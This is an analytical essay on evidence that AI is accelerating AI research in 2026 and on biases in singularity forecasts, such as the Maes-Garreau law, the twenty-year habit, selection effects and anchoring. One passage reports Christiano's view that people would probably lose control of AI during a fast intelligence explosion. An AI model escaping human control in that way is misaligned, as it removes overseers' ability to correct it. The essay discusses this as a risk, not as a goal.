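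A survey of OpenAI's research staff gives a rough idea of how useful the agents are. The median answer was that a team would give up 40% of its people for three months to keep the agents. If a team's output is proportional to its size, the agents make the remaining 60% as productive as the full team would be without them, a gain of about two thirds. The median answer to a separate question was that a team would give up 30% of its computing power to keep them. The staff seem to value a given share of their computing power more than the same share of their colleagues, which supports the view that experiments limit research. Both questions were hypothetical, though.

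OpenAI's use of agents has grown much faster than its models have improved. By October its researchers were running 11 times as much agent work as in May. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report by the Russian technology site iXBT, puts OpenAI's progress since August 2025 at 16.4 points a year on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. That is only about 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch AI estimated for leading models since late 2024. The average doesn't show a recent acceleration, but it could hide one, because most of the period came before the surge in agent use.

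*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

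Naam objects that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors, which is easier than advancing the frontier. The estimate also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Thezvi notes that one could argue from the public models alone that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

Anthropic employees who used the company's strongest internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The company's progress had only about doubled. The figures cover different periods, but the difference is so large that employees must be overestimating their gains or other parts of the research must be holding them back, and both are plausible.

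METR saw no evidence that shortages of computing power, data or new methods would stop further progress in the next 12 months. This is some evidence that progress will not hit a limit soon. But METR changed its mind about these limits several times as Anthropic gave it more information, and was not confident in its finding.

None of this reveals f, because AI still mainly assists people at both companies, and the equation applies only once AI takes over the research. Evidence for a positive f would have to show the pace rising repeatedly as the software improved, without a matching rise in spending on chips.

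### Patel, Christiano, Thorstad and Erdil

In an essay of 13 November, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI would change AI research as it has changed mathematics. He said that AI systems as good as the best human AI researchers were a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months, according to Buntz's *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement will set*. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* also quotes his prediction that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030.

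Patel argues that AI went from failing at simple addition to solving famous problems in about three years, and that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI now does best, because in both someone with enormous persistence could find many improvements. The comparison works well for tasks with a clear score, such as making a training program run faster. It is weaker for ideas that take an expensive training run to test, since a computer can check a proof with little computing power. METR also found that models did badly at designing evaluations, which suggests that persistence can't always replace judgement.

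Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, is more worried about the near term. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, by thezvi, quotes Patel's summary that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, unless companies slow down. Christiano expects that people would probably lose control of AI systems during a fast intelligence explosion, and that companies' risk assessments might not reveal the danger in time. Even if an explosion isn't the most likely outcome, a one-in-three chance of losing control would justify great caution.

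The philosopher David Thorstad objects to the intelligence explosion on the grounds that research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, which is a reason to expect a low or negative f. Anthropic's doubled pace is evidence that AI research hasn't slowed down yet, but it is a weak test of Thorstad's main point, which is about whether growth can be sustained through many rounds of improvement. It covers only one year, when budgets were rising and people were still in charge.

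Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, took a middle position in a debate that Patel published on 27 November. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median of 2040 for full automation. The 2040 date is far from Patel's and Christiano's partly because full automation is a much broader event than the automation of AI research. Erdil and Christiano are closer on the explosion itself. Christiano gave it a one in three chance over a single year and Erdil one in five over about two years, so they disagree substantially, but both consider an explosion within that time a real possibility.

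## Whether predictors favour their own lifetimes or twenty years from now

Some critics suspect that predicted dates for the singularity depend more on the forecasters than on the growth curves or measures of AI ability they cite. One theory is that people who hope the singularity will save them from death expect it just before they would otherwise die. Another is that people always put it about twenty years ahead, because that is close enough to interest others but too far off for them to be proved wrong soon. Researchers have tested both ideas by comparing the predicted dates with the predictors' ages and the years they wrote.

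### Pattie Maes's talk and Kevin Kelly's list

In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea" at the Ars Electronica festival. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who attended, she had looked for everyone who had publicly predicted that people would download their consciousness into computers, and had compared each predicted date with the year the predictor would turn seventy. Brooks wrote that the years matched in every case. *Lifeboats for All* (Futility Closet, 2013) reprints his account.

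Nobody can check this, because *The Maes-Garreau Point* (Kelly, 2007) reports that Maes didn't write up the talk or keep the data. The Ars Electronica festival catalogue lists Maes under a different title, "Building Artificial Creatures". The match might have an innocent explanation. Predictors who were between 30 and 50 in 1993 would turn 70 between 2013 and 2033, and hardware curves like Moravec's put computers as powerful as the brain in much the same period. This would not explain an exact match for each person, but Brooks didn't say how close the matches were.

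Kelly, an editor of the magazine *Wired*, turned the story into the Maes-Garreau law, named partly after Joel Garreau, a journalist who thought that people tend to expect any technology that seems achievable to arrive within their own lifetimes. Kelly worded the law as "Most favorable predictions about future technology will fall within the Maes-Garreau Point". This point is the latest date within the predictor's lifetime. He suggested that people not only hope to survive but also find it hard to picture the world after their own death, and so set their forecasts before it.

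Kelly's wording requires only a weak law, that people expect the technology at some time before they die. Maes's result supports a stronger one, that they expect it just before they die.

Kelly also collected all the singularity predictions he could find and the predictors' birth dates. About half of the predicted dates fell within the predictor's lifetime, assuming that everyone would live to 100. This is poor support even for the weak law, because half is not "most" and the assumed lifespan is generous. For a 45-year-old, any date in the next 55 years would count as within their lifetime.

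Critics soon complained that the list misreported people's predictions. It gave 2004 for Bostrom, who had spread his probabilities over the whole century and beyond. For Yudkowsky, it used the earliest year of a range. It gave 2070 for the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, although he had also said AI might take from 5 to 500 years. The list also seemed to leave out people who expected such machines long after their own deaths but didn't call the event a singularity.

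### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 dates

Armstrong and Sotala had much more data. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, researchers for the Singularity Institute, had searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Many contained no date, such as the claim that computers can't think because they have no bodies, but 95 gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. For a range, he took the midpoint and rounded down. If a prediction gave a year with a 50% probability, he used that year, and for a survey of experts he used the median answer. When someone gave a date only for partial AI or superintelligence, he used that date unchanged. He had to judge from the context whether a phrase like "within thirty years" meant a range or a deadline.

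Those judgements can move a date by decades. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives the example of one person who says AI will come "in about 100 years" and another who says "within about 100 years". They probably mean about the same thing, but Armstrong's method could date their predictions 50 years apart.

Armstrong and Sotala tested the strong law on the 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the predictor would live. Only 12 (22%) put AI within five years of the predictor's expected death, before or after. They concluded that the law was false for their data.

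The discussion under Armstrong's *AI timeline predictions* (2012) contains the individual gaps from an earlier version of this test. Sotala assumed that people would live to 80 and counted each person only once, which left 37 predictions. They ranged from 41 years before the predictor's expected death to 184 years after it. Seven fell in the ten years before expected death, two in the year of death and five in the ten years after. If people were predicting that AI would arrive just in time to save them, far more predictions should fall in the ten years before death than in the ten years after. The difference was only two, which chance could easily produce.

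The median of the 37 was two years after death, but that doesn't show that the law holds. A typical predictor is about 50 and, on Sotala's assumption, has 30 years left, so a typical forecast of about 30 years will land near that person's death anyway. The strong law requires each person's date to depend on their age, so a 40-year-old should expect AI in about 40 years and a 70-year-old in about ten.

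AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* found almost no correlation (−0.017) between a forecaster's age and the predicted time to AI. It used an edited version of the data that left out survey results, duplicates and repeat forecasts by the same person within ten years. A correlation is sensitive to extreme values, so a few forecasts of AI centuries from now could have hidden a weak relationship. Sotala's list of gaps doesn't have that problem, and it shows no clear pattern either.

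The data gave little more support to the weak law. In Sotala's larger sample of 65 predictions, 31 put AI before the predictor's expected death and 34 after it. When he counted only each person's first prediction, the figures were 19 and 27. Even a clear majority would have meant little, because a 30-year-old who expects to live to 80 satisfies the weak law with any date in the next fifty years.

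### Whether human-level AI is the right event

AI Impacts points out that human-level AI would not by itself save anyone from death, though mind uploading or a singularity might. If wanting to live biases people's forecasts, the bias should be strongest in forecasts of those two events. Maes asked about uploading, but Armstrong and Sotala tested predictions of human-level AI.

This objection is weaker for people who expect one event to lead quickly to the other. According to Kelly, Maes's colleagues believed that the first superhuman AI could immediately develop uploading technology, so their dates for the two should be nearly the same, whereas Kurzweil puts 16 years between human-level AI and the singularity, long enough that an elderly person might live to see the first but not the second.

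The tests are therefore strong evidence against the strong law for human-level AI, but nobody has used data that others can check to test Maes's original claim about uploading. AI Impacts suggests also looking for wishful thinking by checking whether people who expect AI to be good for humanity expect it sooner. Kokotajlo and Christiano would be exceptions, since both take very early dates seriously and fear the outcome. A hope of immortality can't easily explain their forecasts, though an early date can have other uses, such as raising money.

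### Kurzweil's age

Critics most often have Kurzweil in mind. He was born in 1948, so he will turn 81 in 2029, his date for human-level AI, and 97 in 2045, his date for the singularity. Whether his predictions fit the Maes-Garreau law, which says that people tend to predict dates just within their own lifetimes, depends on which event is counted and how long he can expect to live.

| Lifespan assumed | Year it ends for Kurzweil | Human-level AI in 2029 | Singularity in 2045 |
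|---|---|---|---|
| 70, as in Maes's talk | 2018 | 11 years too late | 27 years too late |
| 80, as in Sotala's test | 2028 | 1 year too late | 17 years too late |
| 100, as in Kelly's list | 2048 | 19 years to spare | 3 years to spare |

A critic who may choose both the event and the lifespan can make almost anyone of his generation fit the law.

Kurzweil certainly has a motive. *Machines of Loving Grace* reports that his father died of a heart attack at 57, when Kurzweil was 22. He has kept 50 boxes of his father's letters, music and bills, and hopes AI will use them, along with DNA from the grave and the memories of people who knew his father, to create a convincing copy of him. Kurzweil plans something similar for himself if he dies too early, with instructions for future machines to scan his frozen body and sort through his belongings.

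Ray Kurzweil hopes not to die. In 2024 he told an audience that people who look after themselves will reach "longevity escape velocity" by 2029, when medicine would start adding at least a year to their life expectancy for every year that passed. The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg* quotes his forecast that people will largely overcome disease and ageing by the end of the 2030s. He expects the singularity in 2045, when he would be 97, but if he is right about 2029, he only needs to reach 81 by ordinary means.

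This forecast fits the Maes-Garreau law better than any of his others, because what it predicts would directly save his life and its date falls near the end of a normal lifespan. He has been too optimistic about such technology before, wrongly claiming in 2009 that by 2024 it would be able to return him to a biological age of 40.

The case that Kurzweil chose dates he would live to see is weaker for his predictions about AI and the singularity. He put the singularity in 2045, when he would be 97, and someone who wanted a date he would survive to see would probably have chosen an earlier one. Kurzweil could have predicted 2035, when he would be 87, by lowering the threshold he had set for the singularity.

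Other people's forecasts also suggest that the method mattered more than the predictor's age. Yudkowsky was a teenager in 1996 when he extended hardware trends to a singularity by 2021. Under the strong law, he would have predicted one around the middle of the century or later. He used the same kind of evidence as Kurzweil, who is some thirty years older, and got an earlier date. A motive is a good reason to check Kurzweil's assumptions closely, but it can't show that they are wrong.

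Kurzweil also has not postponed his dates to keep them far in the future. His forecast for 2029 was thirty years away when he made it in 1999 and three years away in 2026.

### The twenty-year habit

Armstrong and Sotala found more support for the suspicion that predictors favour a date about twenty years away than for the suspicion that they favour their own lifetimes. Of the 62 predictions they labelled expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, and so did 13 of the 33 they labelled non-expert (39%). Good made a similar forecast in 1962, three years before his better-known paper, when he thought that a computer able to design a better computer was likely by 1978.

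The comparison between experts and non-experts was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" rather than, for example, a model or an argument. Kurzweil, Moravec, Good and Brooks all appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the error but defended the broader conclusion that experts predict AI badly. He noted that they disagree widely, that many of their forecasts have failed, and that psychologists would expect expertise to be hard to develop in this area.

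The overall share doesn't depend on those labels, but Armstrong's way of choosing years may have inflated it. Under the midpoint rule, "within forty years" became a forecast of twenty years if he read it as a range. Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 becomes 2017, 24 years after he wrote. When Armstrong redid the analysis for Grace with AI Impacts' version of the data, which generally treats a deadline as a date, 36% of predictions fell between 10 and 25 years ahead. The share is the same as before, but the band is wider, so the preference for twenty years looks less sharp.

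Bostrom gave the standard explanation for predicting dates about twenty years away in *Superintelligence*: "Two decades is a sweet spot for prognosticators of radical change". A date that close gets attention but leaves time for a series of breakthroughs that the predictor can only vaguely imagine. Shorter forecasts are easier to doubt, because a technology that will have a big impact in five or ten years is usually already in limited use. Twenty years may also be about as long as the predictor's remaining career, which limits the damage to their reputation if nothing happens.

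This is plausible, but people can invent an explanation like it for almost any date. Grace raised the problem in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, asking whether a purely self-interested predictor would choose twenty years. A commenter compared AI predictors with bank economists, who also want attention and a defensible position. The commenter had never seen these economists make an explicit forecast more than ten years ahead. Economists benefit from making frequent short-term forecasts because they can remind people of the ones that came true. If similar incentives lead economists to choose five years, they don't explain why AI predictors choose twenty.

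Predictors may also have copied one another. Open Philanthropy (2016) found that about 70% of the individual forecasts it collected came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists in the 1990s, and people who answered the same interviewer's questions in 2011 and 2012. Members of such groups can settle on similar dates without considering what would help their careers.

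A forecast of twenty years can also be reasonable. In *Review of Flesh and Machines*, Kurzweil (2002) noted that Brooks, who had made fun of other people's convenient dates, agreed with him that computers would match the brain's processing power within a couple of decades. By Moravec's estimate of that power, computers roughly did.

### What unbiased forecasts would look like

Forecasts made in the same year can cluster at twenty years ahead without being biased, because people with the same evidence should give similar answers. But if forecasters followed the evidence, their dates would cluster around a calendar year, and the distance to it would usually shrink. People with good reason to expect AI in 2035 would have put it fifty years ahead in 1985 and twenty years ahead in 2015. A cluster that stayed twenty years ahead for decades would be evidence of bias. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that the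 expected date had been receding by a year every year since the 1940s.

A forecast that always puts AI twenty years away can be rational. Suppose someone thinks that if AI hasn't arrived yet, it has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after twenty years is 0.966²⁰, or about 50%, so the date by which it has an even chance of arriving is always twenty years away. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* makes the general point that some reasonable forecasts look the same after time has passed. But a forecaster who wasn't sure of the 3.4% should lower it as years pass without AI and raise it when AI research makes unexpected progress. The forecast would stay at twenty years only if these two effects cancelled out.

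AI Impacts showed that comparing failed predictions with a whole collection is misleading, because short forecasts fail first. Armstrong and Sotala had made this comparison using 15 predictions whose dates had passed by 2012 without AI arriving. Those predictions had looked about as far ahead, with a similar spread, as the whole collection, which Armstrong and Sotala took as evidence that people were repeating old errors. But suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By the end of 2010, all three sets of 10-year forecasts would have failed, but only two of the 20-year sets and one of the 30-year sets. Half of the failures would be 10-year forecasts, compared with a third of all the forecasts. If the failed predictions look like the whole collection, the newer predictions must have been different from the older ones.

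AI Impacts found that people writing before 2000 and people writing later predicted dates a similar number of years away, with differences small enough to be chance. But most of the predictions were made within about twenty years of one another, which is too short a period to reveal much of a shift. All six predictions from before 1980 were shorter than the overall median of 30 years. That would happen less than 2% of the time if the earlier predictors had been like the later ones.

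Those six people may not have been typical of their time. In the early 1970s Donald Michie surveyed 63 researchers, and their median answer was fifty years, although the survey offered no options between twenty and fifty. In an interview transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil recalls that experts polled at a Stanford conference about his 2029 forecast gave an average of 100 years. The habit seems to occur mainly among people who chose to publish a date. AI Impacts found only weak evidence that they keep their dates a fixed distance away for their own benefit.

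### The short forecasts of 2025 and 2026

Many recent forecasts look far less than twenty years ahead. In December 2025, Bloomberg Law's *There's a Better Way to Predict Where AI Is Headed* reported that Altman expected AI to exceed human intelligence by 2030, five years ahead. The AI Futures Project's dates are closer still, and even Erdil's median for full automation is 14 years ahead.

Researchers who answer surveys have moved in the same direction. In the AI Impacts surveys, the even-chance date for machines that outperform people at every task was 45 years ahead in 2016, 38 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024, so the forecasts did not settle at twenty years. Between 2016 and 2022 the date itself hardly moved, and the wait shortened by about a year each year. Then language models improved quickly, and within two years the date became 18 years earlier. Forecasts should behave roughly like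 this if people are responding to evidence, though respondents gave much later dates when asked about occupations, which shows that the surveys have other problems.

Kokotajlo's forecasts changed even more. In 2018 he gave probabilities that implied a 50% chance of human-level AI by about 2070, half a century away. By August 2026 his median forecast for an automated coder, a somewhat easier milestone, was 15 months away.

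Bostrom's reasoning can explain part of this change. He thought a very short forecast required technology that was already in limited use. AI agents now are, so a forecaster no longer has to imagine a long series of unknown breakthroughs. But a date in 2027 or 2030 doesn't protect a forecaster's reputation as a date twenty years away was supposed to. Most of these forecasters will still be working when the date passes, and people will remember what they said.

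The Maes-Garreau law is also nearly useless for short forecasts. Almost every working adult can expect to live another four years, so almost any forecast that short fits the weak version, that predictors choose dates within their own lifetimes. The strong version, that they choose dates near the end of their lives, fits badly, since Altman, for example, will be 45 in 2030.

Forecasters could still replace the habit of saying "twenty years away" with one of saying "three years away". Kokotajlo's dates don't show this so far, because the time left until his predicted date for an automated coder shrank sharply between December 2025 and August 2026, but eight months is too short to rule it out. If AI still depends on human researchers in 2030 and the same forecasters then say 2033, the suspicion that they have formed this habit will be much harder to dismiss.

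## Who makes predictions and which ones are heard

Published dates for the singularity can be too early on average even if every forecaster is sincere and has no preferred year. People choose whether to work on AI, whether to speak about its arrival and what to print, and someone later decides which statements count as predictions. Each of these choices makes early dates more likely than late ones to end up in the record. This is a selection effect, a distortion that occurs when the people or statements one sees are not typical of the whole group.

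### From an opinion to a recorded date

The filtering starts when people choose a career. A person's forecast depends partly on knowledge of AI and partly on other things, such as general optimism about technology. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that optimists are more likely to enter the field, so AI researchers will tend to expect human-level AI sooner than equally well-informed outsiders would. The same selection happens again when researchers decide whether to work on AGI. The resulting bias mainly affects forecasts based on personal judgement. It affects explicit calculations less because others can check the steps, although someone still has to choose the inputs.

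People must then have a reason to state their predictions. They are more likely to state a belief if they think others don't share it, which favours both very early and very late dates, but concern about the future favours only early ones. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* points out that someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to write about its effects than someone who expects it in a hundred, and that publishers probably find a book predicting the earlier date more interesting.

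Late dates can also go unrecorded without anyone rejecting them. Suppose ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects AI in the middle of a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but the other five will probably leave it out because they don't expect it to exist by then. The median of all ten dates is 2050, but the median of the five that appear in the books is 2025.

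People who compile predictions can make a similar mistake. The dataset that Armstrong and Sotala used counted Kurzweil's bet with Kapor as a prediction by Kurzweil but not by Kapor, although both men had bet on what would happen by 2029. An earlier version also contained several forecasts of 70 years from a group whose members had apparently chosen between "within 70 years", much later and never. The compilers had recorded only the people who chose the first answer. If the first option had been "within 40 years", the same group would have seemed to predict AI in 40 years. AI Impacts later tried to remove such entries, but no list of dates can include people who think human-level AI will never come.

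People who report on a survey also choose which of its results to mention. *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told* argues that experts' forecasts are later than people usually report, and puts the median expert's chance of full automation at 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. A reader who sees only one year from a survey can't tell how much of the range lies beyond it.

### How far apart the groups are

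To see how much it matters who makes the predictions, AI Impacts divided the people in Armstrong and Sotala's dataset into four groups. It took the first year in which each person seemed to think AI more likely than not to have arrived. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives these medians for predictions made since 2000:

| Group | Number of predictions | Median year |
|---|---|---|
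| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Everyone else | 6 | 2101 |

People working on AGI predicted dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers did, and about as early as the futurists did. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, adds that about 85% of the AGI researchers gave an earlier date than the median AI researcher. The median of a collection of "expert" dates can therefore shift by many years depending on how many of the experts work on AGI.

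The groups are small, and the predictions span at least 12 years. One of Grace's colleagues sorted the people quickly, relying partly on his own knowledge of them, and probably knew some of their dates already. The figure of 2101 is especially weak because it comes from six people. A separate survey by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, suggested that computer scientists and other academics held fairly similar views.

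AI Impacts also compared public statements with surveys. Answering a survey takes much less effort than writing a book, and people usually agree to take part before they see the questions. Survey results should therefore depend less on who chooses to speak and who gets published. The median date in public statements was earlier than the median in surveys, but by less than a decade at "a very rough estimate".

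Surveys and public statements could agree closely and both give dates that are much too early, because surveys mostly ask people who have already chosen to work in AI. About 80% of the surveys that AI Impacts had recorded were aimed at AI or AGI researchers. Agreement between the two therefore doesn't rule out a large effect of career choice on predictions.

Differences in who replies can still skew a survey. For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers, paid those who took part and described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% answered. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely than average to reply and expected high-level machine intelligence earlier. Their lower response rate probably made the survey's date slightly later, whereas most of the other filters make dates earlier.

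### Knowledge or selection

AGI researchers might give early dates because they know more. If human-level AI were close, the people building it would probably notice first, then other AI researchers, then everyone else. Apart from the futurists, the groups in AI Impacts' comparison follow that order, from earliest dates to latest. Grace also mentions the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long their own projects will take.

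Greater knowledge would be a reason to trust the AGI researchers more than others, whereas selection or the planning fallacy would be a reason to push their dates later. Grace considered whether the spread of the dates could show which explanation is right. The planning fallacy might shorten every predicted wait by the same proportion, while selection would make the AGI researchers' dates resemble the early part of the other researchers' dates. Greater knowledge might put their dates closer together. But the resulting graphs would look much alike, and all roughly fit the data.

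Short-term forecasts offer a better test, because people who know more should make more accurate ones. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses forecasts from 421 people surveyed by AI Digest. Those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 tended to predict higher AI benchmark scores for the end of 2025 than those who expected it later. The second group was slightly more accurate, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.39).

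This provides no evidence that the people with early dates knew more, but the test could easily have missed a real advantage. Half of the participants expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so the test had hardly any sceptics to compare them with. People who predict the same benchmark scores for next year can also disagree about what those scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Erdil, who differ on how well benchmarks measure progress toward human-level AI.

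A forecasting tournament on long-term risks produced a similar result for expertise in general. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy* found that, on 38 questions settled by mid-2025, experts in the relevant fields did as well as superforecasters, people with exceptional records in predicting political and economic events. Both groups underestimated progress in AI.

The people closest to the technology appear to have predicted the 18 months to October 2026 more accurately than others did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies had mostly predicted it slightly too early. In the December 2024 survey of researchers, for example, the median date for AI to solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize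 problem (one of seven famous questions in mathematics) was about 2054. AI appears to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, and a proof found with AI settled another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November.

Company leaders can see unreleased models, so they may well have known more. But when progress is unexpectedly fast, anyone who habitually gives early dates will look well informed. A period of slow progress would better distinguish knowledge from optimism, since knowledgeable forecasters should notice the slowdown and move their dates back, while the dates of people who were merely optimistic would prove too early. Researchers could also ask students for a date before they choose a field and again several years later. Future AGI researchers should already give earlier dates than their classmates if selection explains the gap, whereas their dates should move earlier after they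 start work if knowledge explains it.

### A panel that asks everyone

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. The panel avoids some of these filters by inviting a chosen group of people and asking them all the same questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. LEAP also surveys about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

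In the first three waves, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts. This is some evidence that career choice doesn't greatly affect forecasts, at least between these broad groups. The heads of AI companies differed much more from the rest. They predicted human-level or superhuman AI for 2026 to 2029, while the average expert gave only a 23% chance to the "rapid" scenario, which was closest to their claims, and a 28% chance to a scenario in which progress nearly stopped.

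In its eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked when AGI would arrive. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. Running the system may cost at most five times as much as the human labour.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median answer was 80% in both groups. The institute then asked when this would happen, assuming that it did. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

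People can easily leave out this assumption when they repeat these dates. Someone who gave the experts' median answer to each question would put the chance of AGI at 40% (half of 80%) by 2050 and at 50% only by the late 2050s.

Groups with a stronger interest in AI have given much earlier dates. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers 59 people who attended a meeting on threats to human survival, half of whom gave a year between 2031 and 2036. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports the average forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, and notes that Metaculus users also seem unusually interested in AI.

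| Who answered | When in 2026 | Event | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety leaders | February | AI able to take over more than 90% of the jobs of 2025 | 2033 |
| Metaculus users | February | AI that meets four conditions, including skill with robots | 2033 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April to May | AGI by LEAP's definition, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |
| LEAP experts | April to May | AGI by LEAP's definition, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |

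Different definitions may explain part of the gap. LEAP's definition requires AGI to be on sale and able to do every non-physical occupation, while the safety leaders' definition allowed it to be unable to do a tenth of all jobs. But the safety leaders' definition also included physical work, and several of them said this had made their dates later. Selection probably explains much of the rest, because, as a commenter on the safety leaders' survey pointed out, people who think AGI is far away have less reason to make a career of AI safety.

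LEAP published two more waves over the summer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the ninth, and its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the tenth, which ended on 7 July. Neither gives a new date for AGI, so the spring figures don't reflect the autumn's results in mathematics.

### Forecasts built on the same data

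In the eighth wave, LEAP also asked how long METR's time horizon for 80% success would be at the end of 2026. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which was within the range of those medians more than seven months before the end of the year.

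Three groups with very different backgrounds gave almost the same answer, which was probably too low. A shared source could explain both the agreement and the low estimate. At the seven-month doubling time that METR reported in 2025, 1.5 hours in April becomes 3.4 hours by the end of December. At METR's newer figure of 131 days, it becomes 5.8 hours, close to the forecast of 6 hours from Todd, who is also on the panel.

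The match doesn't prove that the panellists used the older trend, since some may have reached a similar number by instinct. But if most of them used the trend, the agreement between experts and superforecasters would add little to what METR had already published.

The AI Digest survey contains clearer evidence of people reacting to the same information. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which the previous best score was 2%. Among people who answered the survey before the announcement, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was about 30% below the eventual score, while among those who answered afterward it was about 10% above. The errors partly cancelled out, and the overall median was almost exactly right.

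Errors can't cancel out when forecasters all make the same one. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the real figure was $30.4 billion. Participants could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, but only 58% of those ranges did.

### Anchoring on well-known dates

Forecasters may also start from a number they have heard and adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. The revenue question is a small example. The survey gave participants an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, and many multiplied their starting figure by two or three. The correct figure was about $6.4 billion, and tripling it gives $19.2 billion, so starting from the correct figure would have removed less than a quarter of the error.

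Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045 are the best-known dates in the field, so other forecasters may be anchoring on them. The futurists' median in AI Impacts' comparison is 2031 and the LEAP superforecasters' date is 2047, but this closeness is only weak evidence of copying. Forecasters can reach a similar date independently, as Moravec did when he published a calculation pointing to the 2020s a year before Kurzweil gave the date of 2029. The experts polled about that date at Stanford did not anchor on it, since their average answer was a hundred years.

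Dates can also match by accident. The year 2047 is the LEAP superforecasters' median for AGI, the 2023 survey's even-chance date for machines that beat people at every task, and Roodman's median for infinite economic output. The superforecasters could have remembered the survey, but Roodman published three years before it and was predicting a different event. Researchers would learn more from an experiment in which they mention 2045 to half of a group and 2100 to the other half, then ask everyone for a date.

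### Deference in small communities

There is better evidence that forecasters borrow dates from people they trust, because some of them say so. In October 2022, 91 users of two forums where people discuss AI risk answered a survey about whose timelines they relied on. The most common answers were their own judgement and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy who had built a model of when the computing needed to train human-level AI would become affordable. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Kokotajlo, Christiano and Yudkowsky were among the next most common. The respondents volunteered, so they may not have been typical even of those forums, and some may have overstated their independence.

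*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* suggests ways to disclose whose work a forecast relies on. In one of its examples, someone says they spent 30 minutes putting their own numbers into Cotra's model, got a median of 2030, and haven't studied the model enough to know whether its assumptions are right. Without that explanation, 2030 would look like a forecast independent of Cotra's.

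Relying on someone who has thought harder about a question is often sensible, but it can distort the public record. Suppose three people would independently say 2030, 2045 and 2060. The first publishes 2030. The second averages 2045 with that and publishes 2037 or 2038. The third averages 2060 with the mean of the two published dates and gets about 2047. The published dates span 17 years instead of 30, and their average is 2038 instead of 2045. The result depends on who speaks first, and the filters on speaking make the first speaker more likely to have an early date.

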